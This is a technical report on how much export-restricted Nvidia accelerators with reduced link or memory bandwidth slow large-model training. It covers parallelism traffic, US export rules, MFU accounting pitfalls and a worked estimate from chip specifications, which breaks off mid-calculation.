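# Measuring how much restricted bandwidth slows AI training

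## Restricted accelerators and what training uses bandwidth for

AI developers train large models on accelerators, which are chips built for matrix arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs. A training run uses a cluster of hundreds or thousands of these chips. Its speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and on bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip from its own memory and from other chips. After a US export rule of October 2022 limited how fast exported chips could exchange data, Nvidia made versions of its accelerators for China that calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. How much longer does training take when a chip has less bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed?

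The ratio of a restricted chip's link bandwidth to the original chip's is a poor guide to how much training slows. Nvidia's H800 has 44% of the link bandwidth of the H100, the chip it derives from, but a run would take 2.25 times as long only if it consisted entirely of transfers over that link. Arithmetic fills much of the time, and engineers schedule many transfers to run while the arithmetic units are busy. The slower link lengthens a run only by adding exposed communication, data transfer that leaves the arithmetic units idle. An estimate therefore has to start from what data moves during training, when it moves, and over which connection.

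Training uses three main connections. The first is between an accelerator and its own attached memory. The rate at which the accelerator reads and writes that memory is called memory bandwidth, and on an H800 it is 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The second is the scale-up link, which joins the accelerators in one server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction on the H800. The third is the scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, which joins the servers to one another. A common network card of the H800's generation gives each accelerator 50 GB/s. On an H800, the scale-up link therefore has about one-seventeenth the bandwidth of memory, and the scale-out network has a quarter the bandwidth of the scale-up link.

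### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens, called activations, by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Comparing the model's predictions with the real text gives an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. The optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times with nearly the same pattern of data transfers, so an engineer can learn a lot about the whole run by carefully measuring a few steps.

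Even a single chip has to read weights and activations from its attached memory before its arithmetic units can work on them. How much this slows the chip depends on how many times it uses each value it reads. A matrix multiplication in training handles thousands of tokens together, so the chip can use each weight thousands of times, and the arithmetic usually takes longer than the reading. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip multiplies each matrix by a single vector. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the chip then does so little arithmetic per byte that memory bandwidth becomes the main bottleneck. Training also has some low-reuse operations, such as the normalization between layers and the optimizer's update, which reads and rewrites every weight along with some running statistics but does only a handful of operations on each.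 Slower memory lengthens these operations first, and slows the big matrix multiplications only when the cut in bandwidth is deep.

No single accelerator can hold a large model. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill more than eight H800s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, without counting gradients or activations. Engineers therefore divide the work among chips in four main ways, usually combining several. Each way puts its traffic in a different place.

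Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weight matrices and computes a partial result for every token, and the chips must add their partial results together before any of them can continue. This usually happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In a model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per token, processing 8,000 tokens at a time, each sum covers 64 million numbers, or 128 megabytes at two bytes each. One forward and backward pass takes 320 such sums. The chips often have little other work to do while they wait, so much of this traffic is exposed. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server, on the scale-up link, where a cut to NVLink bandwidth slows it directly. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training on the H800.

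Pipeline parallelism instead divides the layers among groups of chips, so that one group holds layers 1 to 10, the next holds layers 11 to 20, and so on. Only the activations at the boundary between groups move forward, and the matching gradients move back. In the example above, a stage of ten layers needs one 128-megabyte transfer each way, whereas tensor parallelism needs forty sums. The scale-out network can easily carry this traffic. The main drawback is a different kind of idle time, because the later stages have nothing to do until the first activations reach them.

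Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 routes every token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one expert that all tokens share. Engineers spread the experts over many chips, so nearly every chip has to send data to nearly every other. The chips exchange data twice per layer in the forward pass, first to send tokens to their experts and then to return and combine the results. The backward pass repeats both exchanges.

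Zhao and colleagues give the sizes. A token in DeepSeek-V3 is about 7,000 numbers. It goes out at one byte per number and comes back at two, for nine experts:

(1 + 2) bytes × 7,000 × 9 = 189,000 bytes per token per layer.

In their worked example, a system that answers users processes 32 tokens per chip at a time. The two exchanges take 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB/s. Training handles far more tokens at once, so these times do not apply to it, but the volume of data per token in the forward pass follows the same formula. Traffic to an expert in the same server can use the scale-up link, while traffic to any other expert has to cross the scale-out network.

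Mixture-of-experts models also have less arithmetic to overlap with this traffic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, while Meta's Llama 405B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token, needs 2,448 billion. This is one reason the same cut in bandwidth can slow one model very little and another a good deal, so a chip has no single slowdown figure.

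Data parallelism gives each copy of the model, or replica, its own share of the batch to process. The replicas have to average their gradients before the optimizer can update the weights. This traffic depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of tokens, so a larger batch means less traffic per token. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the gradients come to 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If 128 chips share one replica, each has to exchange a little over 6 gigabytes per step with its counterparts in the other replicas. The exchange can overlap with computation, because the gradients of the last layers are ready early in the backward pass and can be sent while the chips work on the remaining layers. Data parallelism mostly uses the scale-out network, although the software often sums gradients inside a server first, over the scale-up link. Some widely used variants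 also divide the weights among the replicas to save memory, which adds traffic because the chips have to collect the weights again before using them.

Overlapping communication with computation also takes up computing capacity, because on Nvidia's chips some of the processor blocks that do the arithmetic have to manage the transfers. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the 132 blocks on each H800, or about 15%, to communication during training. An estimate that counts only the time spent waiting for transfers leaves out this lost capacity.

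Slower NVLink and slower memory therefore affect training differently. Cutting NVLink bandwidth hurts tensor parallelism most, and expert parallelism to the extent that experts share a server. It doesn't affect pipeline traffic between servers or the speed of the network cards. Zhao and colleagues describe H800 servers with eight InfiniBand cards of 400 gigabits per second, one per chip, and Nvidia's H100 server has the same number and speed. Comparing the two servers can therefore come close to isolating the effect of the NVLink cut. Slower memory, by contrast, affects work inside every chip, however the engineers divide the model.

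### The chips

The table gives peak arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS) for BF16, a 16-bit number format that is standard in training. The Nvidia rows are for the versions that mount on a server board, and the A100 and A800 rows are for the 80-gigabyte models. The NVLink figures for the H100 and H800 come from Zhao and colleagues, and all other figures come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

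| Chip | Peak BF16 arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up bandwidth, both directions added (GB/s) | Scale-up bandwidth, each way (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 300 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 450 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 200 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 450 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 450 |
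| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 | 784 | 392 |

Two habits of the manufacturers can throw an estimate off by a factor of two. Nvidia quotes NVLink bandwidth with both directions added together, so the H800's 400 GB/s means 200 GB/s out and 200 GB/s in at the same time. A calculation that divides the bytes a chip sends by 400 GB/s will give half the true transfer time. Even 200 is optimistic, since Zhao and colleagues put the achievable rate at about 160 GB/s, and for small messages they count on 40 of the network card's 50 GB/s. Nvidia's brochures also often print an arithmetic figure twice as high as the one above, which holds only for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Ordinary training does not use such matrices. (Real runs stay well below the dense peak as well. The usual measure of how far below is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU.)

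DeepSeek's figure of 400 GB/s for the H800 is better than the roughly 300 GB/s given in some early press reports, because the company ran a cluster of these chips and designed its model around their limits. DeepSeek's engineers also mention a cut to the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models.

Dividing peak arithmetic speed by one-way link speed gives the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to send one byte. This is about 1,000 for the A100, 1,600 for the A800, 2,200 for the H100 and 4,900 for the H800. The restricted A800 therefore has more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the unrestricted H100, on which engineers train very large models without trouble. The H800 combines the arithmetic speed of the newer generation with the link speed of the A800. The restriction should therefore slow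 training more on the H800 than on the A800, and evidence about one chip does not transfer directly to the other.

The H20 is restricted in arithmetic rather than bandwidth. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput, the same NVLink bandwidth and faster memory, so it can do only about 330 operations per byte sent over NVLink. Training on an H20 is slow mainly because the chip calculates slowly. The H200 is an H100 with faster and larger memory, so comparing the two helps show how much memory bandwidth affects training speed.

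Huawei's Ascend 910C packages two processor dies together. On paper, its balance of arithmetic and link speed is close to the H100's, and its memory is slightly slower. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor series, the Ascend 950, for release during 2026. Huawei advertised the series' arithmetic speed in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so it does not fit the BF16 column. The two announced versions have memory bandwidths of 1.6 and 4 TB/s, and the slower one clearly combines strong arithmetic with weak memory.

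### What the export rules have limited

The specifications of the A800 and H800 result from one threshold in US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, began to require a license for advanced AI chips going to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for chips that met two conditions. A chip's total transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, adding both directions, had to be at least 600 GB/s, and its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation had to be at least 4,800.

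The A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s of NVLink alone and an arithmetic score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either number, and it cut NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s on the A800 and H800. The rule also counts the PCIe bus to the server's main processor, which adds 64 GB/s on an A800 and 128 GB/s on an H800. The totals are 464 and 528 GB/s, both below the 600 GB/s threshold. BIS excluded connections to volatile memory from the count, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth.

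This arrangement lasted a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the entry, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard confirms in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* that the change removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. The new rule kept the arithmetic score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to Mondaq, the main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. An official told Export Compliance Daily that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same performance.

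Slower links no longer exempted a chip from the rules, so the A800, with a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, with about 15,800, now needed a license. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which a lower category of controlled chips begins. Its die is roughly 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is only about 2.9. Because the rule no longer limited bandwidth, Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed NVLink and better memory than the H100 had. US rules therefore produced chips with full arithmetic speed and slow links for only a short time, but the chips Nvidia delivered in that period, including DeepSeek's 2,048, kept working.

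In April 2025, the US government again restricted chips by bandwidth, through a letter to one company. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a license to export to China the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." This was the first time in this series of controls that an accelerator's memory bandwidth counted. By late July, the administration had signaled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025).

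In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a threshold for memory bandwidth in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The thresholds of 2022 and 2023 determined whether a chip needed a license, while this one determines how BIS reviews the application. BIS had presumed denial for exports from the United States to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets further conditions. DRAM bandwidth here includes all traffic between the chip and its working memory, whether or not the two share a package.

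The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's commentary, calculates a performance score of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s for the H200, and 20,800 and 6 TB/s for the MI325X, which is just within the rule's limits. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter has to declare it and an independent US laboratory has to confirm it before shipment.

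One of the conditions makes a return of the H800 pattern unlikely by this route. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total that US customers have received of it, and the product must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. On that wording, a version made for the Chinese market, with slower links or memory, would have an allowance of zero.

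The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It is meant to stop those companies from using restricted chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, at one data center or a group of linked ones. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million. The threshold measures only arithmetic performance, so an H800 and an H100 count equally, regardless of how fast each trains.

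Under the rules published as of December 2026, TPP and performance density determine which accelerators need a license, while TPP and memory bandwidth determine which applications for China get a case-by-case review. The published rules set no ceiling on link speed between chips. BIS separately controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators use, which affects how much bandwidth Chinese manufacturers can build into their own chips.

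## Choosing the measure and the baseline

To work out how much slower an H800 trains than an H100, an analyst needs a measure of training speed and a run to compare against. Both choices can change the answer a lot. For example, the model FLOP utilization (MFU) of DeepSeek-V3's training run can be calculated as anywhere from 19.5% to 43.7%, depending on what the analyst counts. That range is wide enough to hide a large bandwidth penalty or to make one appear where there is none.

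### Measures of training speed

Engineers can read the simplest measure straight from a training log:

tokens per second per chip = tokens per step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips)

Tokens per second per chip measures how fast a particular model trains on a particular chip. Dividing one chip's figure by another's gives their speed ratio without any estimate of the arithmetic, so this is the safest way to compare two chips on the same model. The figures aren't comparable across models, because a token takes about ten times as much arithmetic in Llama 405B as in DeepSeek-V3.

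Time-to-train answers the question of when the model will be ready:

time-to-train = total tokens ÷ (tokens per second per chip × number of chips) + time lost to stoppages

In this formula, the number of tokens is fixed. If engineers have changed the model to suit a slower link, the better measure is the time to reach a fixed quality, such as a set error on text held back from training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes one such change, which reduced network traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A limit like this makes every step faster. If it also made the model learn less from each token, the run would need more tokens to reach the same quality, which tokens per second does not measure.

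Cost per token is for deciding whether a chip is worth its price:

cost per token = price per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per H800-hour and reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 36 cents per million tokens. Rental prices depend on supply and bargaining as well as speed, so a difference in cost per token does not isolate the effect of bandwidth.

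MFU is the measure that developers publish most often. It gives the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model:

MFU = tokens per second per chip × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

The operations per token come from a formula rather than a measurement. The common rule is six operations per active parameter. The forward pass multiplies and adds once for each weight, which makes two, and the backward pass takes twice as many. Attention, the part of each layer in which a token draws information from other tokens, adds arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model that includes it:

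operations per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × sequence length

The second term can be large. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The total is 57.9 billion operations per token, and attention accounts for 12.9 billion of them, or 22%. (The count leaves out the parameters of the embedding table, a lookup that involves no multiplication.)

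### Slowdown and throughput loss

Once there are figures for two chips, the difference between them can take two forms:

slowdown = restricted time ÷ unrestricted time − 1

throughput loss = 1 − restricted tokens per second ÷ unrestricted tokens per second

Throughput loss equals the slowdown divided by one plus the slowdown. The distinction hardly matters for small effects, since a 5% slowdown is a 4.8% throughput loss. But a 25% slowdown is a 20% throughput loss, and a run that takes twice as long has a 100% slowdown and a 50% throughput loss.

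MFU adds another way to state the same gap. If two chips have the same peak FLOP/s but one reaches 40% MFU and the other 32%, the difference is 8 percentage points, a 20% loss of throughput or a 25% slowdown. This report gives slowdowns unless it says otherwise, because the question is how much longer training takes. Throughput loss is useful for comparing prices, because a chip with 20% lower throughput costs the same per token as the original if its rent is also 20% lower.

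### The baseline

Ideally, the comparison runs the same job on two sets of chips that are equal in number and differ only in bandwidth, with each set using the software best suited to it. The same job means the same model, data, batch size, text length and number format. The H800 and H100 come close to differing only in bandwidth. For the scale-out network, *Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (Wang, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) compared two clusters of identical 40-gigabyte A100s with the same software versions, one with 200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per chip and the other with 100.

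The restricted and baseline clusters have to have the same number of chips because throughput per chip usually falls as a cluster grows and more chips have to exchange data. A company with restricted chips may buy more of them to finish on time. The restriction then raises the company's costs instead of delaying its training, and cost per token measures that increase.

Software is the easiest condition to get wrong. Engineers measure the unadapted penalty if they run software and a model designed for the H100 unchanged on both chips. The residual penalty is the difference that remains when they tune separately for each chip and compare the best results. Both penalties are useful to know, but they may differ greatly.

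Running software written for the H800 on both the H800 and the H100 would also tend to understate how much the restriction slows training. DeepSeek's software uses no tensor parallelism, so on an H100 it would leave much of the faster link unused, and the two chips would probably train at almost the same speed. But engineers who had H100s from the start could have used tensor parallelism or a different model design, and might have trained faster.

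The software version also matters. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Throughput on the same chips rose by 57% between January and December 2024, so the January software had a 57% slowdown relative to the December software, with no change in bandwidth. An analyst who compared an early H100 result with a late H800 result could easily find that the restricted chip was faster.

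### One run, four values of MFU

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek has published enough to redo the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day:

272.8 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,542 tokens per second per chip

At their figure of 250 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 385 trillion useful operations per second, or 385 TFLOPS. Dividing by the BF16 peak of 989 gives an MFU of 38.9%. Three other ways of counting give different results for the same run:

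| What the count includes | Operations per token (billions) | Achieved TFLOPS per chip | Peak TFLOPS | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and the whole attention matrix | 280 | 432 | 989 (BF16) | 43.7% |
| Parameters and the causal half of the matrix | 250 | 385 | 989 (BF16) | 38.9% |
| Six times the 37 billion active parameters | 222 | 342 | 989 (BF16) | 34.6% |
| Parameters and the causal half of the matrix | 250 | 385 | 1,978 (FP8) | 19.5% |

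The first two rows differ in how they treat attention. The attention matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens in a text. A model that predicts the next token may look only at earlier ones, so about half of the entries never affect the result, and modern software skips them. Zhao and colleagues publish both versions. The 280 billion in the first row is their figure of 432 TFLOPS divided by 1,542 tokens per second.

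The common rule of six times active parameters gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations, which excludes attention. The first two rows differ by about 30 billion operations, which is the amount for half the attention matrix. Adding that to 222 billion gives roughly 250 billion again, so the two published counts agree with the rule once attention is included.

The last row uses a different peak. DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak is twice its BF16 peak, but Zhao and colleagues divide by the BF16 peak. Neither peak is quite right for this run, because DeepSeek kept attention and a few other operations in higher precision. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for mixed formats. The effective peak is the total number of operations divided by the time the chip would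 need if it ran each operation at the peak for its format. With the 30 billion attention operations at the BF16 peak and the other 220 billion at the FP8 peak, the effective peak is about 1,770 TFLOPS and DeepSeek-V3's MFU is about 22%.

All of these conventions are defensible, but comparing runs that use different ones can be misleading. Suppose an H100 run and an H800 run are equally fast, but the H100 developer counts the whole attention matrix and the H800 developer uses the common rule. Their MFUs would be 43.7% and 34.6%, which would look like a 26% slowdown on the H800. If the H800 developer also used the FP8 peak, the false slowdown would be well over 100%. Differences in accounting can therefore be larger than the bandwidth effect the analyst is trying to measure.

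Mistakes in the calculation can also distort MFU. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia describe a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54.27%, apparently one of the best in the company's fleet. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work at full width. The corrected MFU was 18.45%. Pedersen's team found the error with hardware counters, which record how often a chip's matrix units are busy and don't require a formula for the model. Counters are a good check, although they also include padding and repeated work, which MFU leaves out.

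Comparisons between training frameworks have the same weakness. *ForgeTrain* (2026) compares two frameworks on Huawei's Ascend chips. It counts its own framework's operations one type at a time but does not state whether the other framework uses the same count.

### Chips with different peaks

Even with perfect accounting, MFU is a poor way to compare chips whose peaks differ. Take an H20 at a hypothetical MFU of 90% and an H100 at 40%:

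H20: 0.90 × 148 = 133 TFLOPS

H100: 0.40 × 989 = 396 TFLOPS

The H100 does three times as much work per second as the H20 at less than half the utilization. A high MFU on an H20 would be unsurprising because the chip can do so few operations per byte. The H800 and H100 have the same peak speed, so the ratio of their MFUs equals the ratio of their actual speeds, provided both MFUs use the same count of operations.

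The number format can create the same problem on a single chip. In Patel and Nishball's December 2024 results, MFU was 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so the FP8 run still processed about 46% more tokens per second. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 6,144 GPUs in which engineers sometimes switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. Throughput stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the peak in the formula was lower.

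Papers differ on which peak throughput to divide by. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the peak for whichever format the run uses, while the benchmark in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* also divides by the BF16 peak for 4-bit training, with the caveat that the result measures effective throughput, not how busy the 4-bit units are. A fast enough 4-bit run could score above 100% by that definition.

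### Repeated work and lost time

Training stores activations from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, which takes a lot of memory. Engineers can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later. With full recomputation, the chip does the forward pass twice, so a step takes about four units of arithmetic instead of three. MFU, properly defined, excludes the repeated forward pass. A related measure, hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), counts every operation the chip performs.

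HFU can hide a large difference in speed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that a training step for a trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s took 94.4 seconds with full recomputation and 71.5 seconds with the paper's method, which recomputes very little. The faster version had an HFU of 57.0% and an MFU of 56.3%. Scaling by step time gives the slower version an MFU of about 42.6%, and counting the extra third of arithmetic from recomputation gives it an HFU of about 57%. The two versions have about the same HFU, although the slower one takes 32% longer per step.

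Published figures sometimes mix the two measures. Pedersen and colleagues describe a case in which the reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% when the count began to include recomputation. This matters for restricted chips because engineers may change how much they recompute when they adapt a run. DeepSeek-V3 recomputed only a few operations that take little compute, and its count of 250 billion operations per token can include almost none of them.

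The choice of which time to count matters even more, because exposed communication is time spent waiting. For traces from Google's TPU accelerators, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model's operations by only the time when those operations were running, so a slower link could lengthen every step without changing the result. *ThunderSync* (2026) reports "active MFU", which sounds similar but divides by the full duration of each update, including idle periods. The "GPU utilization" reading on monitoring dashboards is not a substitute for MFU, because it may stay high while a chip waits for its memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out.

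Over a whole run, failures and restarts add up as well. DeepSeek's figure of 272.8 billion tokens a day excludes them. DeepSeek gives the batch as 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens each, and Zhao and colleagues give 19.926 seconds per step:

15,360 × 4,096 ÷ 19.926 × 86,400 = 272.8 billion

So the daily figure is projected from the time for one step, assuming 24 hours of uninterrupted training. The pre-training total of 2.664 million chip-hours looks like a projection too, since it is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion. That many chip-hours would take 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek says it never had to roll training back, so the real duration may have been close to 54 days, but hardware problems can stop a run without causing a rollback.

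Other runs lose much more than a projection would suggest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 21.9 days of training on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, during which the run recovered from interruptions 103 times. Only 77.0% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model, a share the company calls goodput. After a restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal MFU. Reflection AI counts that warm-up against MFU rather than goodput, which lowers the average MFU from 21% to 18%.

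Some of this lost time does not depend on bandwidth. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loading time of 33 minutes after a restart on a cluster of 504 GPUs, and concludes that a faster network would probably not reduce that time much.

Someone planning a run should include stoppages in time-to-train, because the delivery date depends on them. A bandwidth comparison can include or exclude stoppages, as long as it treats both chips the same way. If both chips lose the same share of time, the measured slowdown is the same either way. Including stoppages for only one chip is a serious error. At 77% goodput, a run takes 30% longer than its productive steps alone, and that difference would look like a 30% slowdown.

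### Checking a quoted figure

- Look for tokens per second per chip on both chips. If there is only MFU, recalculate both values with the same count of operations, then multiply each by the peak its developer used.
- Establish whether the percentage is a slowdown, a throughput loss or a difference in MFU points.
- Compare the model, batch size, text length, number format and number of chips.
- Find out which chip the engineers tuned the software for, and how old each version is.
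- Check that the operations exclude recomputation and that the time includes waiting.
- Make sure that failures and restarts count on both sides or on neither.
- If engineers changed the model to suit the restricted chip, ask for the time to a fixed quality.

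## Calculating the interconnect penalty from specifications

An analyst who has neither chip can still estimate the penalty of a slower link with pencil and paper. The method needs each chip's arithmetic rate and one-way link bandwidth, plus a count of the operations and bytes in a piece of training:

computation time = operations ÷ arithmetic rate

communication time = bytes ÷ bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, combines the two times into a range. If every transfer runs while the chip calculates, the step takes as long as the longer of the two. If the chip always stops calculating to wait for data, the step takes their sum:

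larger of the two ≤ step time ≤ sum of the two

The upper limit is at most twice the lower one. This range is accurate enough for planning a run, but a factor of two is large compared with the interconnect penalties, so the analyst also has to judge how much of each transfer can overlap with arithmetic.

### Counting the bytes

Most of the traffic in tensor and data parallelism comes from one operation, the all-reduce, which adds up partial results from several chips and gives every chip the total. Suppose eight chips each hold a list of partial results, and all the lists have the same length. Each chip receives the other seven chips' values for one eighth of the list and adds them to its own. It then receives the other seven finished eighths from the chips that computed them. In each of these two steps, a chip receives 7/8 of the list's length, so with N chips, each chip receives 2(N − 1)/N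 times the length of the list in total.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) prove in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that this is the minimum traffic when chips pass partial sums to one another. Network switches that do the additions themselves can cut the traffic by about half.

Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer. Each covers h numbers per token, where h is the model's hidden width (the number of activations that represent a token). With t chips, that makes 4 × 2(t − 1)/t × h = 8h(t − 1)/t numbers per token per layer. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the same formula. The table gives the volumes for all four kinds of parallelism at two bytes per number, except that expert parallelism often uses a smaller format in one direction.

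| Parallelism | Bytes each chip sends | Arithmetic that can overlap with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor, over t chips | 16h(t − 1)/t per token per layer | Little, because the next operation needs the result |
| Data, over d replicas | 4P(d − 1)/d per step, for P parameters on the chip | The backward pass and the next forward pass |
| Pipeline | 4h per token per step, for a chip in the middle of the pipeline | Other microbatches, though the transfer is short anyway |
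| Expert, k experts per token | k × h × (bytes out + bytes back) per token per layer, in each pass | The arithmetic of a second microbatch |

In data parallelism, a large enough batch hides the all-reduce behind the backward pass. The backward pass does about four operations per parameter per token, and the all-reduce moves about four bytes per parameter, so the transfer fits inside the backward pass if each replica processes at least F/B tokens per step, where F is the arithmetic rate and B the bandwidth. For an H100 with 989 TFLOPS and one 50 GB/s network card, that is about 20,000 tokens. A dense model trained on 2,048 such chips with a batch as large as DeepSeek-V3's, 63 million tokens, would process about 31,000 tokens per chip, which is enough even if every chip held its own replica.

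Scheduling can reduce the overlap between communication and arithmetic. Engineers often split a replica's share of the batch into microbatches, which go through the model one after another. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (Subramanian, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the chips exchange gradients only during the backward pass of the last microbatch, and collect the updated weights during the forward pass of the next step's first microbatch. Each transfer can then overlap with only one microbatch's arithmetic. Still, the exchange happens once per step, so any part that doesn't overlap with arithmetic is usually short compared with the whole step.

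Pipeline traffic is negligible by comparison. For a stage of ten layers with h = 8,192, the transfer over a 50 GB/s card takes about 1.3% as long as the arithmetic. Subramanian's team assumes that none of this transfer overlaps with computation and finds that the assumption hardly matters. The chips lose more time sitting idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With p stages and m microbatches, they are idle for a share (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the step, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 microbatches. The step lasts as long as m + p − 1 microbatches, so if slow links make every microbatch 20% longer, the whole step, including the idle time, also becomes 20% longer.

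Expert parallelism is harder to calculate because its traffic uses both the scale-up link and the scale-out network. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the individual chips. In the forward pass, each layer therefore moves at most 4 × 21,000 = 84,000 bytes per token over the network, which takes 2.1 microseconds at the 40 GB/s they assume. NVLink carries at most 189,000 bytes, which takes about 1.2 microseconds at the H800's achievable 160 GB/s and roughly half as long on an H100. The two transfers can run at the same time, and the network transfer takes longer with either chip, so by this estimate the NVLink cut adds no time to the exchange.

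Without overlap, though, the network transfers alone would make a training step take about twice as long as its arithmetic, on both the H100 and the H800. The transfers take 4.2 microseconds per token per layer if the backward pass moves as many bytes as the forward pass. The arithmetic takes about 4.1 microseconds at the H800's BF16 peak (250 billion operations per token divided by 61 layers).

### Splitting a dense model over eight chips

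Tensor parallelism inside a server is where slower NVLink should hurt most. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters: 4h² in attention and 8h² in the block that follows it. At six operations per parameter, a token costs 72h² operations per layer, or 9h² on each of eight chips. The communication is 16h × 7/8 = 14h bytes. Per token and layer:

computation time = 9h²/F

communication time = 14h/B

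communication ÷ computation = 14F/(9hB)

A model with h = 8,192 gives these ratios:

H100: 14 × 989 × 10¹² ÷ (9 × 8,192 × 450 × 10⁹) = 0.42

H800: 14 × 989 × 10¹² ÷ (9 × 8,192 × 200 × 10⁹) = 0.94

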